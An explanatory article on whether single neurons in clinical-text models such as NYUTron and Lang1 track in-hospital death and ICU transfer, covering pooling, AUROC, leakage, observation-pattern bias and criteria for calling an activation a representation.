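# Do neurons in clinical-text models track patient outcomes?

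## Clinical-text models, their neurons and the outcomes they predict

A clinical-text foundation model is a language model trained on the notes hospital staff write about patients and used as the starting point for many prediction tasks. It can use an admission note to estimate the probability that the patient will die during the stay, or a discharge note to estimate the probability that the patient will return to hospital within a month. The model contains thousands of small numerical units, called neurons, each of which takes a value as the model processes a note. The question is whether single neurons, or small sets of them, carry information about what later happens to the patient, and what that would show about how the model represents the patient's condition. No published study appears to have scored the neurons of a model trained on notes one at a time against deaths or transfers to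 intensive care, so the evidence comes from related experiments, some much closer to that case than others.

A foundation model is one that can perform many different tasks after training on a large, mostly unlabelled dataset. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (2023) reviews more than 80 such models in medicine, including models of free text and models of structured records (lists of diagnosis codes, drugs and laboratory values). It found a large gap between how researchers tested these models and the clinical value they assumed the models had. Two models from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, show how free-text models work and how well they predict events that hospitals record.

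### From notes to a probability

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the earlier of the two models, NYUTron, and described it in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. In the first stage, pretraining, they used 7.25 million notes on 387,144 patients, about 4.1 billion words. They hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained a network of 109 million parameters to fill the gaps, without using any outcome labels.

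In the second stage, fine-tuning, they replaced the layer that predicts missing words with a small linear classifier and trained the entire network on notes labeled with, for example, whether the patient died in hospital. The classifier outputs a probability for each patient. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, so a given neuron may respond differently afterwards, and anyone making a claim about a neuron has to specify which version of the model they mean.

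The later model family, Lang1, comes from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. Its three sizes have 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and its training text mixes 80 billion tokens of clinical notes with 627 billion tokens from the internet. Lang1 learns to predict the next token rather than a hidden one, and it needs no separate classifier. The researchers append a multiple-choice question to the note (will this patient die during the admission? A for no, B for yes) and take the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two letters. Normalising them gives the probability of death:

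P(death) = exp(score of B) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

The team built a benchmark, ReMedE, from 668,331 notes to test Lang1. Its five tasks are to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, an index of chronic illness, and denial of the insurance claim. The main test notes date from 2024, later than anything in the training data, so the test resembles a hospital using a model on new patients. The preprint's abstract calls the death task "30-day mortality", but the label in its methods is a discharge status of "Expired", which means death during the stay, however long it lasted.

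The results use AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it, where 50% is chance. Without fine-tuning (the "zero-shot" setting), Lang1-1B reached only 56% on death in hospital and between 43% and 55% on the other tasks. A revision of the paper under the same title, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports that DeepSeek R1, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, scored 60.4% to 71.1% on four of the tasks and 94.2% on death in hospital. Fine-tuned Lang1-1B scored only 1.7 points higher than DeepSeek R1 on death in hospital.

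Jiang and colleagues suggest that death is the exception because the signs of approaching death in a note closely resemble published medical literature and case reports, which are plentiful in web text. This is plausible, since journals and charts describe septic shock and kidney failure in much the same way, while little about how an insurer denies claims appears online. But it remains a hypothesis, because DeepSeek R1 also differs from Lang1 in size and in its training for reasoning, and the paper has no experiment that separates these causes.

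A poor zero-shot score doesn't show that a model's neurons lack information about outcomes, because the score measures only the model's answer, and a model can hold information in its activations without using it in the answer. A result in the 2025 preprint hints at this. After Lang1-1B was fine-tuned on readmission labels alone, its score for predicting death rose from 56% to 84%. Perhaps both tasks use a common measure of how sick the patient is. But fine-tuning changed the weights, so this result doesn't show how much of that measure the model had beforehand. A model can also learn a good deal from labels alone. In the 2026 revision, starting from a pretrained model rather than random weights raised AUROC on readmission by only 4.71 points.

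### From a note to the activation of one neuron

An invented note might read, "81F, pneumonia. BP 82/40 despite fluids. Started norepinephrine." The patient is an 81-year-old woman in shock, and norepinephrine is a drug that raises blood pressure. The model first splits the note into perhaps 20 tokens, since a rare word such as "norepinephrine" breaks into several pieces. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has 768 entries in NYUTron.

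These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in NYUTron. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so every token has a running total that grows from layer to layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A layer makes two kinds of addition:

- Attention moves information between tokens. After it, the vector at "82/40" can reflect the words "despite fluids". In NYUTron information flows in both directions, while in Lang1 it flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the vector at the end of the text can draw on the whole note.
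- The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately, and the neurons sit here. If x is the vector that enters the MLP at token t, neuron i computes

a(i, t) = f(w_i · x + b_i)

where w_i and b_i are weights fixed by training and f is a curve that flattens most negative inputs to nearly zero. The neuron's activation at that token is the single number a(i, t). The MLP multiplies each activation by an output vector and adds the sum to the residual stream. Models of the Llama type, Lang1 among them, multiply two such terms together, but the result is still one number per neuron per token.

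The usual BERT design, which NYUTron is based on, has 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. Some studies instead count each of the 768 entries of a layer's output as a neuron. Both are native units of the network, so readers can't identify "neuron 412" without knowing which kind it is and which layer it is in.

A neuron has a separate activation for each token in a text, which may mean 20 values or 500. Pooling reduces these to one value that can be compared with the patient's outcome. Mean pooling averages the activations over the tokens, and max pooling keeps the largest. A third option takes the activation at a single token, typically a marker at the start of the text in models like NYUTron and the last token in models like Lang1.

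The choice between mean and max pooling can reverse which patient ranks higher. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4.0 at one token of "norepinephrine" in a 20-token note and zero at the other 19. Its mean is 0.2 and its maximum is 4.0. In a second patient's note, also 20 tokens long, the same neuron has an activation of 0.5 at ten tokens and zero at the rest, so its mean is 0.25 and its maximum is 0.5. Mean pooling ranks the second patient higher, while max pooling ranks the first much higher. The mean also depends on note length, and the same single activation of 4.0 in a 400-token note would give a mean of only 0.01.

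"The activation of neuron i for patient p" means the value of a(i, t) pooled over the tokens of that patient's note, in a named layer and version of the model. If the patient has several notes, researchers must also choose one or pool again across them. *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (Yang, 2026) builds a pooling step into a network because the notes are repetitive and the method tries to learn from the most informative ones.

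Both NYU teams cut their fine-tuning notes at 512 tokens, which Jiang and colleagues equate with roughly 400 words. The admission notes in the NYUTron mortality data average about 1,030 words, so for a typical patient, no neuron in the fine-tuned model can respond to anything in the second half of the note.

Once every patient has a pooled vector, a researcher can fit a probe, a simple classifier (usually logistic regression) trained to predict a label from the activations while the model stays frozen. A probe may use all the neurons in a layer, a sparse set of ten, or a single neuron. It can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations in terms of a larger set of learned features. A probe can succeed even if no individual neuron follows a single concept.

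### The hospital data and the outcomes

Outsiders can't access NYU's notes, so most of the research relies on MIMIC, a series of databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers patients in intensive care. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, which holds measurements, orders, diagnoses, treatments and free-text notes without identifying details. *M3*, a paper on conversational access to the database, reports that it currently covers about 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 stays in intensive care. Researchers must take a course in handling human data and sign a use agreement before they can download the data.

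MIMIC-IV keeps hospital records, intensive-care records and notes in separate modules. *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* explains that all the modules share patient and admission identifiers. Researchers can use these identifiers to link a note to an outcome.

Three outcomes recur, and each needs a rule about timing. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) gives a good general rule: the model receives only what staff had documented up to the moment of prediction, and the outcome is determined later.

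Models predict *death in hospital* from notes written at the start of a stay. A discharge summary would be useless for this, because its author already knows whether the patient lived. But the MIMIC-III test set for Lang1 counts notes written up to 120 hours after arrival as admission notes, and by then five days of treatment may have shown how the patient is doing.

Models that predict death after discharge use discharge notes and a fixed time window. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses 49,832 notes from MIMIC-IV and counts deaths outside hospital within 30 days, with labels from an external death registry. The dataset excludes patients who died in hospital or left for hospice care, because their notes would reveal the outcome. Yang predicts death at 15, 30, 60 and 365 days, and finds that models that use the notes generally score about 0.1 higher in AUROC than models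 that don't.

*ICU transfer*, a move into intensive care, has the least settled definition. *Predictive Analytics with Clinical LLMs*, a trade-press article, describes a version with a 30-day window, while ward staff who want an early warning would care about the next 12 hours. The study population also has to be patients who are not yet in intensive care, which makes MIMIC-III a poor source for this outcome.

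The share of patients who have the outcome, its base rate, varies widely across these datasets:

| Outcome | Notes | Base rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | NYU, admission | 1.8–1.9% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Death in hospital | MIMIC-III, admission | 10.6% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | MIMIC-IV, discharge | 3.7% | *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* |
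| Readmission within 30 days | NYU, discharge | 10.8–11.3% | Jiang and colleagues |

### AUROC and rare outcomes

AUROC suits neurons well because it needs only a ranking of patients, in this case by the neuron's pooled activation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died ranks above a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.2 is as informative as one of 0.8, except that the neuron's activation falls as risk rises. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing hospitals but misleading about practical use.

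At a base rate of 2%, close to NYU's, 200 of 10,000 hospital stays would end in death. A test with 70% sensitivity (it flags 70% of the patients who die) and 80% specificity (it leaves 80% of the survivors unflagged) would flag 140 of the 200 who die and 1,960 of the 9,800 who survive. Of these 2,100 flags, 140, or 6.7%, would be correct. This percentage is the test's precision, also called its positive predictive value. With the MIMIC-III base rate of 10.6%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 29%.

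From January to April 2022, Jiang and colleagues ran NYUTron in live use on 29,286 discharges, of which 11.2% led to a readmission within 30 days. Its AUROC was 78.7%. It flagged 82.3% of the readmissions with a precision of 20.6%, which means roughly 13,000 flags, or almost 45% of all discharges.

Studies of rare outcomes should therefore report AUROC together with either precision and sensitivity (also called recall) or the area under the precision-recall curve. The chance level for this area is the base rate, so a score of 0.10 is respectable when 2% of patients die but no better than chance when 10% do.

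Predicted risks must also be calibrated. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), a commentary on models that generate sequences of medical codes, defines this as a predicted risk of 30% corresponding to the outcome in 30% of patients. AUROC cannot detect miscalibration because it depends only on how the scores rank patients, and doubling every score leaves that ranking unchanged. A raw activation of 4.0 is not a probability, so its calibration cannot be checked until a probe fitted to labelled patients converts it into one. A probe fitted where 10% of patients die will overstate the risk where 2% do.

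## What it would mean for a neuron to encode mortality risk or ICU transfer

A researcher who reports that a neuron encodes mortality risk may mean only that its activation tends to be higher in patients who die, or may be making the stronger claim that the model relies on the neuron when it estimates risk. The stronger claim needs a different experiment. This section distinguishes five claims, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, each with its own test.

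1. *The activation is associated with the outcome.* The test is the AUROC of the pooled activation, computed on patients who played no part in choosing the neuron. Luck is a real problem here because a model has so many neurons. If none of the 36,864 MLP neurons in a BERT-sized model had any relation to death, about 1,843 of them would still reach p < 0.05. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowers it to about 0.0000014.
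2. *The activation is selective for the outcome.* Researchers compute the same AUROC for rival labels, such as ventilation, sepsis or age over 80, and check that the neuron separates patients by outcome better than by any of these.
3. *The activation adds information beyond age, diagnosis and treatment.* Researchers fit one risk model on those facts alone and another with the activation added, then compare the two on new patients.
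4. *The model uses the activation in its prediction.* Researchers ablate the neuron, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measure how far the predicted probability of death moves. Ablating randomly chosen neurons gives the comparison.
5. *All of this holds in other hospitals.* Researchers fix the neuron, the pooling rule and any threshold in advance, then repeat the tests on notes from hospitals with different patients, templates and habits.

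A neuron can meet a later criterion without meeting every earlier one. For example, a model may depend heavily on a neuron that adds nothing beyond the diagnosis, because the diagnosis is a good guide to risk and the model represents the diagnosis in that neuron.

### A neuron that follows ventilation

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are on a ventilator. One neuron is active whenever a note contains the word "intubated", which appears in every ventilated patient's note and in no others.

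| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator (neuron active) | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not on a ventilator (neuron inactive) | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The odds ratio for death is (30/70) / (18/882) = 21. The AUROC compares each patient who died with each survivor. The neuron is active in 62.5% of the patients who died and 7.4% of the survivors, so it is active only for the patient who died in about 58% of the pairs, only for the survivor in 3%, and for both or neither in 39%. Counting those 39% as ties worth half, the AUROC is about 0.78.

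The neuron carries no information about who dies among the ventilated patients or among the others, even though these figures are impressive for one neuron. The activation is the same for the 30 ventilated patients who die and the 70 who survive, so the AUROC within that group is 0.5. It is also 0.5 among the other 900 patients.

The neuron passes the test of association but fails the test of selectivity, because its AUROC for ventilation is 1.0. It also fails the test of added information. Log loss, a common measure for this test, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. A model that gives every patient the overall death rate of 4.8% has a log loss of 0.193, and adding the neuron lowers it to 0.149. But a model that already includes each patient's ventilation status has a log loss of 0.149 with or without the neuron.

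Suppose a second hospital ventilates 200 of its 1,000 patients because it does a lot of heart surgery, and many patients spend a few hours on a ventilator afterwards. Again 30 ventilated patients die, as do 18 of the others. The odds ratio falls to 7.7 and the AUROC to 0.72, although the neuron responds to the word exactly as before.

None of these figures shows whether the model uses the neuron to predict risk. It may well, since the word "intubated" is a good indicator of risk. If it does, zeroing the neuron would lower the predicted risk for ventilated patients.

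### What else a neuron could be following

A neuron's activation is a function of the text, so it cannot respond to a death that hasn't happened yet. It can only respond to something in the note that tends to go with death. Invented notes show how researchers could tell the main candidates apart:

| What the neuron follows | How its activation would behave |
|---|---|
| A word ("intubated") | Active on "never intubated", inactive on "on the ventilator since Tuesday" |
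| A diagnosis (respiratory failure) | Active however the note words the diagnosis, and equally so in mild and severe cases |
| Severity of illness | Rises as blood pressure falls and lactate climbs, whatever the diagnosis, including in patients who later recover |
| A clinician's written expectation of death | Active on "prognosis poor, family meeting today", inactive when a patient is getting worse and nobody has remarked on it |
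| The later event itself | Active on "time of death 04:10", inactive once someone deletes that line |

Of the things such a neuron might encode, severity is closest to the patient's actual condition. But severity is hard to separate from the clinician's expectation, because experienced clinicians are often right about who is dying. A neuron that tracks the expectation might have a higher AUROC than one that tracks severity, but it would give clinicians no information beyond what they had already written.

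A neuron that responds to death as a topic does not necessarily encode the patient's risk of dying. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a concept, such as *cat*, from a proposition, such as *the cat sat on the mat*, and points out that probing as usually described recovers only the concept. A neuron that tracks the concept of death would be active on "father died of a heart attack at 52", but one that tracks the proposition that this patient is likely to die should not be.

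### Death and ICU transfer as targets

Death is a biological event that a hospital can record with little ambiguity once a rule specifies when and where a death must occur to count. Transfer to intensive care is a decision that depends on how sick the patient is, but also on whether a bed is free, what local policy requires and what the patient wants. A patient who has refused intensive care may be the sickest on the ward and still be labeled "no transfer".

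Two hypothetical hospitals each have 1,000 ward patients, 50 of whom are deteriorating, and a neuron is active in exactly those 50. The first hospital moves 40 of them to intensive care and nobody else, because the other ten refused. The neuron's AUROC for transfer is 0.99. The second hospital is short of beds and moves only 20 of the 50, but its policy also sends 30 stable patients to intensive care for a night after major surgery, so the AUROC is 0.68. The neuron tracks deterioration perfectly in both hospitals, and its AUROC differs only because different patients are transferred.

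Conversely, a neuron active on "planned ICU bed post-op" would predict transfer very well in the second hospital without tracking deterioration. Researchers can guard against both errors by excluding planned transfers, counting ward deaths separately, and testing the neuron against a physiological definition of deterioration as well as transfer.

Some studies also include treatment decisions in the death label. *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning* (2018) predicted in-hospital mortality from the first hours of an ICU stay, and counted patients as deaths if they died or if their record had a note of "Do Not Resuscitate" or "Comfort Measures Only". The paper did this because such notes change what treatment a patient will get, so staff might not be able to act on a prediction. But patients with a do-not-resuscitate order can go home alive, and under this label a neuron that activates on the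 letters "DNR" would still count as correctly predicting their deaths.

### Leakage and treatment decisions

*Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, defines label leakage as the use of predictors that contain information derived from the target or causally downstream of it. Diagnosis codes are a common source in hospital data. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that coders typically assign them after discharge, for reimbursement, without recording when the clinician made the diagnosis. The database links the code to the correct admission, even though the code wasn't available during the patient's stay.

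*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40.2% of published models for same-admission outcomes used diagnostic codes as inputs. In the study, which covers 180,640 patients, models trained on these codes predicted in-hospital death with high accuracy. The most important codes included "encounter for palliative care" and "brain death", which nearly restates the outcome.

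Free text leaks the outcome in the same way through a late addendum or a note with the wrong timestamp, and the formatting of a discharge note may also depend on how the stay ended. A neuron that responds to any of these would appear to encode mortality risk very well.

Some text gives the outcome away even when the input is limited to what staff had written by the time of prediction. Suppose a note at hour 30 records that the family has chosen comfort care, and the patient dies at hour 60. A model predicting at hour 36 may legitimately read that note. But the note records a decision that itself affects the outcome, since staff then stop treatments that might have delayed the death. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) lists comfort-care orders and withdrawal of treatment among the late events that can inflate apparent performance, and uses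 early observation windows to limit them.

Researchers can also repeat an analysis after excluding patients on comfort measures only. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) does this for its comparison of ICU risk scores, and for one database it identifies those patients from a table of care plans. If a neuron's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.60 after the same exclusion, the neuron had mostly been tracking the decision to limit care.

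Ordinary treatment causes a different problem, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Clinicians give norepinephrine to keep patients in shock alive, but those patients are more likely to die, so the drug's name is associated with death. Treatment also saves some patients who arrive in severe shock. A neuron that tracked severity perfectly would rank some of these survivors above patients who died, so its AUROC for death would be below 1.

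This also limits what the test of added information can show. Patients get these treatments because they are severely ill, so a risk model that includes every treatment already captures much of the severity. Adding information to such a model is a demanding test, and a neuron that fails it may still track severity but duplicate information already in the list of drugs and machines.

### How often clinicians measure

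Hospital staff order more tests for patients who worry them, and order them at odd hours, so the pattern of testing in a patient's record can predict death even without the test results.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted three-year survival in all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of the 272, the presence of a test order was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order (hour, day of the week and ordering frequency) predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

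White blood cell counts show how large the effect can be. Agniel and colleagues found that 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 am were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. They attribute this to doctors generally seeing only sick patients in the middle of the night. The time between tests also mattered. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, but more than 95% for those with an abnormal count at least a year after their previous test.

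Part of the association with the hour comes from a difference between inpatients and outpatients, since early-morning tests mostly come from people already in hospital. Some of the association remained after controlling for the clinical setting. Each model used only one kind of test, so the study doesn't show that timing would predict outcomes better than a full set of results.

The volume of data carries a similar signal. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared the amount of data in the records of 10,000 anaesthesia patients with a standard grading of their physical health. Patients in class 4, who are severely ill, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. Such patterns can be mistaken for physiology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes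 a 24-hour rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more intensive sampling of sicker patients.

These studies establish that observation patterns predict outcomes. They leave open whether the patterns improve on predictions from good physiological data, and whether any improvement holds at another hospital. Pike (2026) tested both questions in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*. He predicted in-hospital death from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay, using three main sets of inputs, each containing the one before. The smallest was a snapshot, mostly the latest recorded values. The next added trajectories, which summarize how severe, variable and fast-changing the measurements were. The largest added observation patterns, meaning how often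 and when staff took measurements.

Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients from one hospital (MIMIC-III). He tested them on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital (MIMIC-IV) and on 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals (the eICU database).

| Information in the model | AUROC, same hospital later | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Snapshot and trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 |
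| Snapshot, trajectories and observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trajectories helped in both places. In eICU they cut log loss by 0.0145 (95% confidence interval 0.0120 to 0.0170), and they helped in 91% of the 79 hospitals with enough patients and deaths to compare separately. Observation patterns helped in the hospital where the model had learned them, but had no clear benefit elsewhere. When Pike weighted every eICU hospital equally, observation patterns made the predictions slightly worse.

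Observation patterns do carry some information outside Boston. When Pike trained on eICU instead, these patterns improved predictions both in eICU hospitals that the model had not seen and in the two MIMIC groups, even after he cut the training set to 7,762 patients. He suggests that a model trained on many hospitals' measurement habits learns the part of the signal that they share. This fits the results, though eICU also differs from MIMIC in its patients and definitions, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

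Pike also tested how much the models with observation patterns depended on timing by deleting about three quarters of the measurements. In one version he deleted them at random, and in the other he kept the same number but spread them across the 48 hours. Spreading them out lowered log loss by 0.043 for the model with observation patterns, but by only 0.007 for the model that included trajectories but not observation patterns. As he acknowledges, deleting particular measurements also removes physiological information, so the difference isn't purely due to timing.

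Pike studied numerical measurements rather than neurons, but his nested design is close to what a test of a neuron needs. Phrases in clinical notes such as "repeat lactate in 2 hours" or "called to bedside overnight" also show how closely staff were watching a patient. A neuron in a model trained at one hospital could track this attention and predict death well there, but predict it less well where staff measure or write differently. To claim that a neuron tracks physiology, researchers should therefore include the number and timing of measurements in the comparison model, along with age, diagnosis and treatment.

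### When an activation counts as a representation

Calling a neuron that passes the statistical tests a representation of the patient's risk adds a further claim, which philosophers have tried to define. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways scientists use the word "representation" into three levels. At the loosest level, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the next level, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could read, and a linear probe is a typical test. At the strictest level, the system must actually use the information.

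The loosest sense doesn't determine what a neuron represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could equally represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture, because its activity correlates with all of them. The ventilation neuron's activation likewise correlates with the word "intubated", with respiratory failure and with death, and correlation alone gives no reason to name the neuron after any one of them. A successful probe doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that information is available in some format.

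Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for claims about components of language models: information, use and misrepresentation. The information criterion is a matter of statistics. If Z is the label and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Z | h) is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected log loss can never be lower than H(Z | h), so a successful probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. In the ventilation example H(Z) is 0.193 and the best possible probe reaches 0.149. The neuron therefore carries 0.043 units of information about death and meets the criterion, provided the threshold is low enough, even though it is useless within each group.

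To test the use criterion, researchers reduce the information about Z in the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model does its task worse. Harding acknowledges that this is hard. The same activations may carry several properties, so removing one can damage another. For example, zeroing a severity neuron might also remove something the model needs to parse the note, so a worse prediction would be weak evidence that the model uses severity. Researchers also do not know in advance how later layers use the information. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make *every* plausible probe less certain about the label, which researchers can only approximate in practice.

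The third criterion is that the activation can be wrong. This criterion comes from an older debate about what thoughts represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The person's mental state is mistaken because it is still about a cat. If it represented whatever triggered it, it would mean "cat or crumpled paper" and could never be mistaken.

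Teleological theories use the idea of a function to explain how a state can be in error. A pineal gland that fails to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because selection favoured the gland for doing so. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating cats and sometimes fail to. Philosophers disagree about how to combine correlation and function. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Fred Dretske's well-known attempt fails. Another approach explains a signal's meaning through whatever responds to it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkey alarm calls, where the behaviour of the monkeys that hear the call determines what it means.

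What a neuron represents depends on how later layers of the network use its activation. In the pretrained model, those layers use it to predict words, so an error is a wrong guess about the text. After fine-tuning on deaths, they may use the same activation to estimate whether the patient will survive. The neuron could therefore represent something about hospital prose before fine-tuning and something about the patient afterwards, even if almost the same notes activate it.

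Errors can also help researchers decide between candidates for what a neuron represents. Suppose the ventilation neuron is active on "patient has never been intubated". This is an error if the neuron represents the patient being on a ventilator, but not if it represents the word "intubated". If it is an error, the model should treat the patient as ventilated and overestimate the risk, which researchers can check.

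*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three criteria for patterns of activation, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the capacity for error doesn't belong on a list meant to diagnose whether something is a representation. It also objects that Harding ties each representation to a task, which makes claims about it less general. This second objection has some force here. Anyone asking how a model represents a patient's condition presumably expects the same neuron to matter for readmission and ICU transfer as well as death, and would have to show that for each task. For a hospital that only wants to know why a model gave a patient a high risk of death, a claim about that task is enough.

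A patient's survival doesn't prove that an estimate of their mortality risk was wrong. If the ventilation neuron represents "this patient will die", it is wrong about 70 of the 100 ventilated patients. If it represents "this patient has a 30% risk of dying", those 70 survivors are expected, and an error would appear only in a group with a different death rate. In the second hospital, where 15% of ventilated patients die, a model that still treated the activation as a 30% risk would overestimate the risk for ventilated patients as a group.

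## Tests of single neurons

No published study appears to have measured how well individual neurons in a model trained on clinical notes track death or ICU transfer. Sushil, Šuster and colleagues (2018) came fairly close in *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes*. They trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) on clinical notes and used the compressed vectors to predict mortality. They also examined which features of the notes the vectors encoded best, but not which individual units track death.

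Recent studies score single features of sparse autoencoders, each of which is a direction across many neurons. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* links such features to predicted mortality in a model that reads notes, and *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) finds single features that separate broad groups of diagnoses well. In a model of structured records, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* found that the strongest single predictor of mortality was a feature for high troponin (a marker of heart damage) together with a raised white cell count. These results do not show whether any single neuron would do as well.

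In the closest test of single neurons, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) searched a model of emergency-department tables for neurons that respond to a single diagnosis. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that a brain might contain a cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

### A search through a model of hospital tables

The model, TabPFN, is a foundation model for tables. It takes a table of patients with known outcomes, along with new patients, and predicts the new patients' outcomes in one pass without changing its weights.

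Knauer and Rodner used MIMIC-IV-ED, which holds emergency-department records from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. Each row describes one visit at triage, with 64 columns covering the patient's history, demographics, vital signs and main complaint. The four tasks were to predict death in hospital, ICU transfer within 12 hours, either of these ("critical outcome"), and admission to hospital. The full training set has 353,150 visits, but few ended in death or ICU transfer, so Knauer and Rodner discarded most visits without the outcome. This left only 512 training visits for death and 2,712 for ICU transfer. TabPFN's AUROC still ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 across the tasks, as good as the best models in an earlier benchmark on the same data.

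Each of TabPFN's 12 layers produces a vector of 192 numbers for each visit. The study counts each entry as a neuron, for a total of 2,304. Each neuron has one value per visit, so pooling over tokens is unnecessary. The concepts are diagnosis codes at three levels of detail: 5,684 specific codes (e.g. cardiogenic shock), 1,239 intermediate codes (e.g. shock) and 24 broad categories (e.g. signs and symptoms).

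For every neuron i and concept j, the researchers estimated the mutual information I(i, j) between activation and diagnosis, the quantity behind Harding's information criterion. They then ranked the neurons. With N neurons,

p_tail(i, j) = (number of neurons n with I(n, j) ≥ I(i, j)) / N

surprisal(i, j) = −ln p_tail(i, j)

Surprisal here measures a neuron's saliency, meaning how strongly it stands out for a concept. It runs from 0 for the least informative neuron to ln 2,304 = 7.74 for the most informative. A surprisal of 7.74 isn't evidence that a neuron carries much information, because some neuron has to rank first for each diagnosis even if the whole network is nearly useless for it.

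Selectivity is the share of a neuron's total surprisal that belongs to one concept out of C:

selectivity(i, j) = surprisal(i, j) / [surprisal(i, 1) + … + surprisal(i, C)]

A neuron that responded to one diagnosis and ranked last for all others would have a selectivity of 1.

To choose the best pair of neuron and concept, the researchers first found the Pareto front, the set of pairs that no other pair matches or beats on both measures. They then rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, added the two, and picked the pair with the highest total, which they call the knee point.

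### What counts as a surprising neuron

Suppose no neuron has a special relation to any diagnosis. A neuron's rank for each diagnosis is then random, p_tail is uniform between 0 and 1, and surprisal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Selectivity becomes one exponential variable's share of a total of C such variables, and the probability that this share is s or more is

(1 − s)^(C − 1)

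With 24 categories, a selectivity of at least 0.3 has a probability of 0.7^23, or about 0.00027. That sounds small, but 2,304 neurons and 24 categories make 55,296 pairs, and about 15 of them would reach 0.3 by luck. Knauer and Rodner therefore take the smaller of the two p-values, for surprisal and for selectivity, and multiply it by the number of tests:

p_comb = 2NC × min(p_tail, (1 − selectivity)^(C − 1)), with a maximum of 1

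Surprisal cannot reach significance after the correction. Its smallest possible p-value is 1/2,304, which the correction multiplies by 2 × 2,304 × 24 to give 48. As the paper acknowledges, significance in effect depends only on selectivity.

These are the knee points for the four tasks:

| Task TabPFN was performing | Neuron | Diagnosis category | Surprisal | Selectivity | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
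| ICU transfer within 12 hours | 113, layer 12 | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission to hospital | 49, layer 8 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | 78, layer 9 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or ICU transfer | 62, layer 1 | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the label for neuron 113 was whether the patient had a code for a congenital malformation. ICU transfer was only the task TabPFN was performing. The paper doesn't score any neuron against ICU transfer or death.

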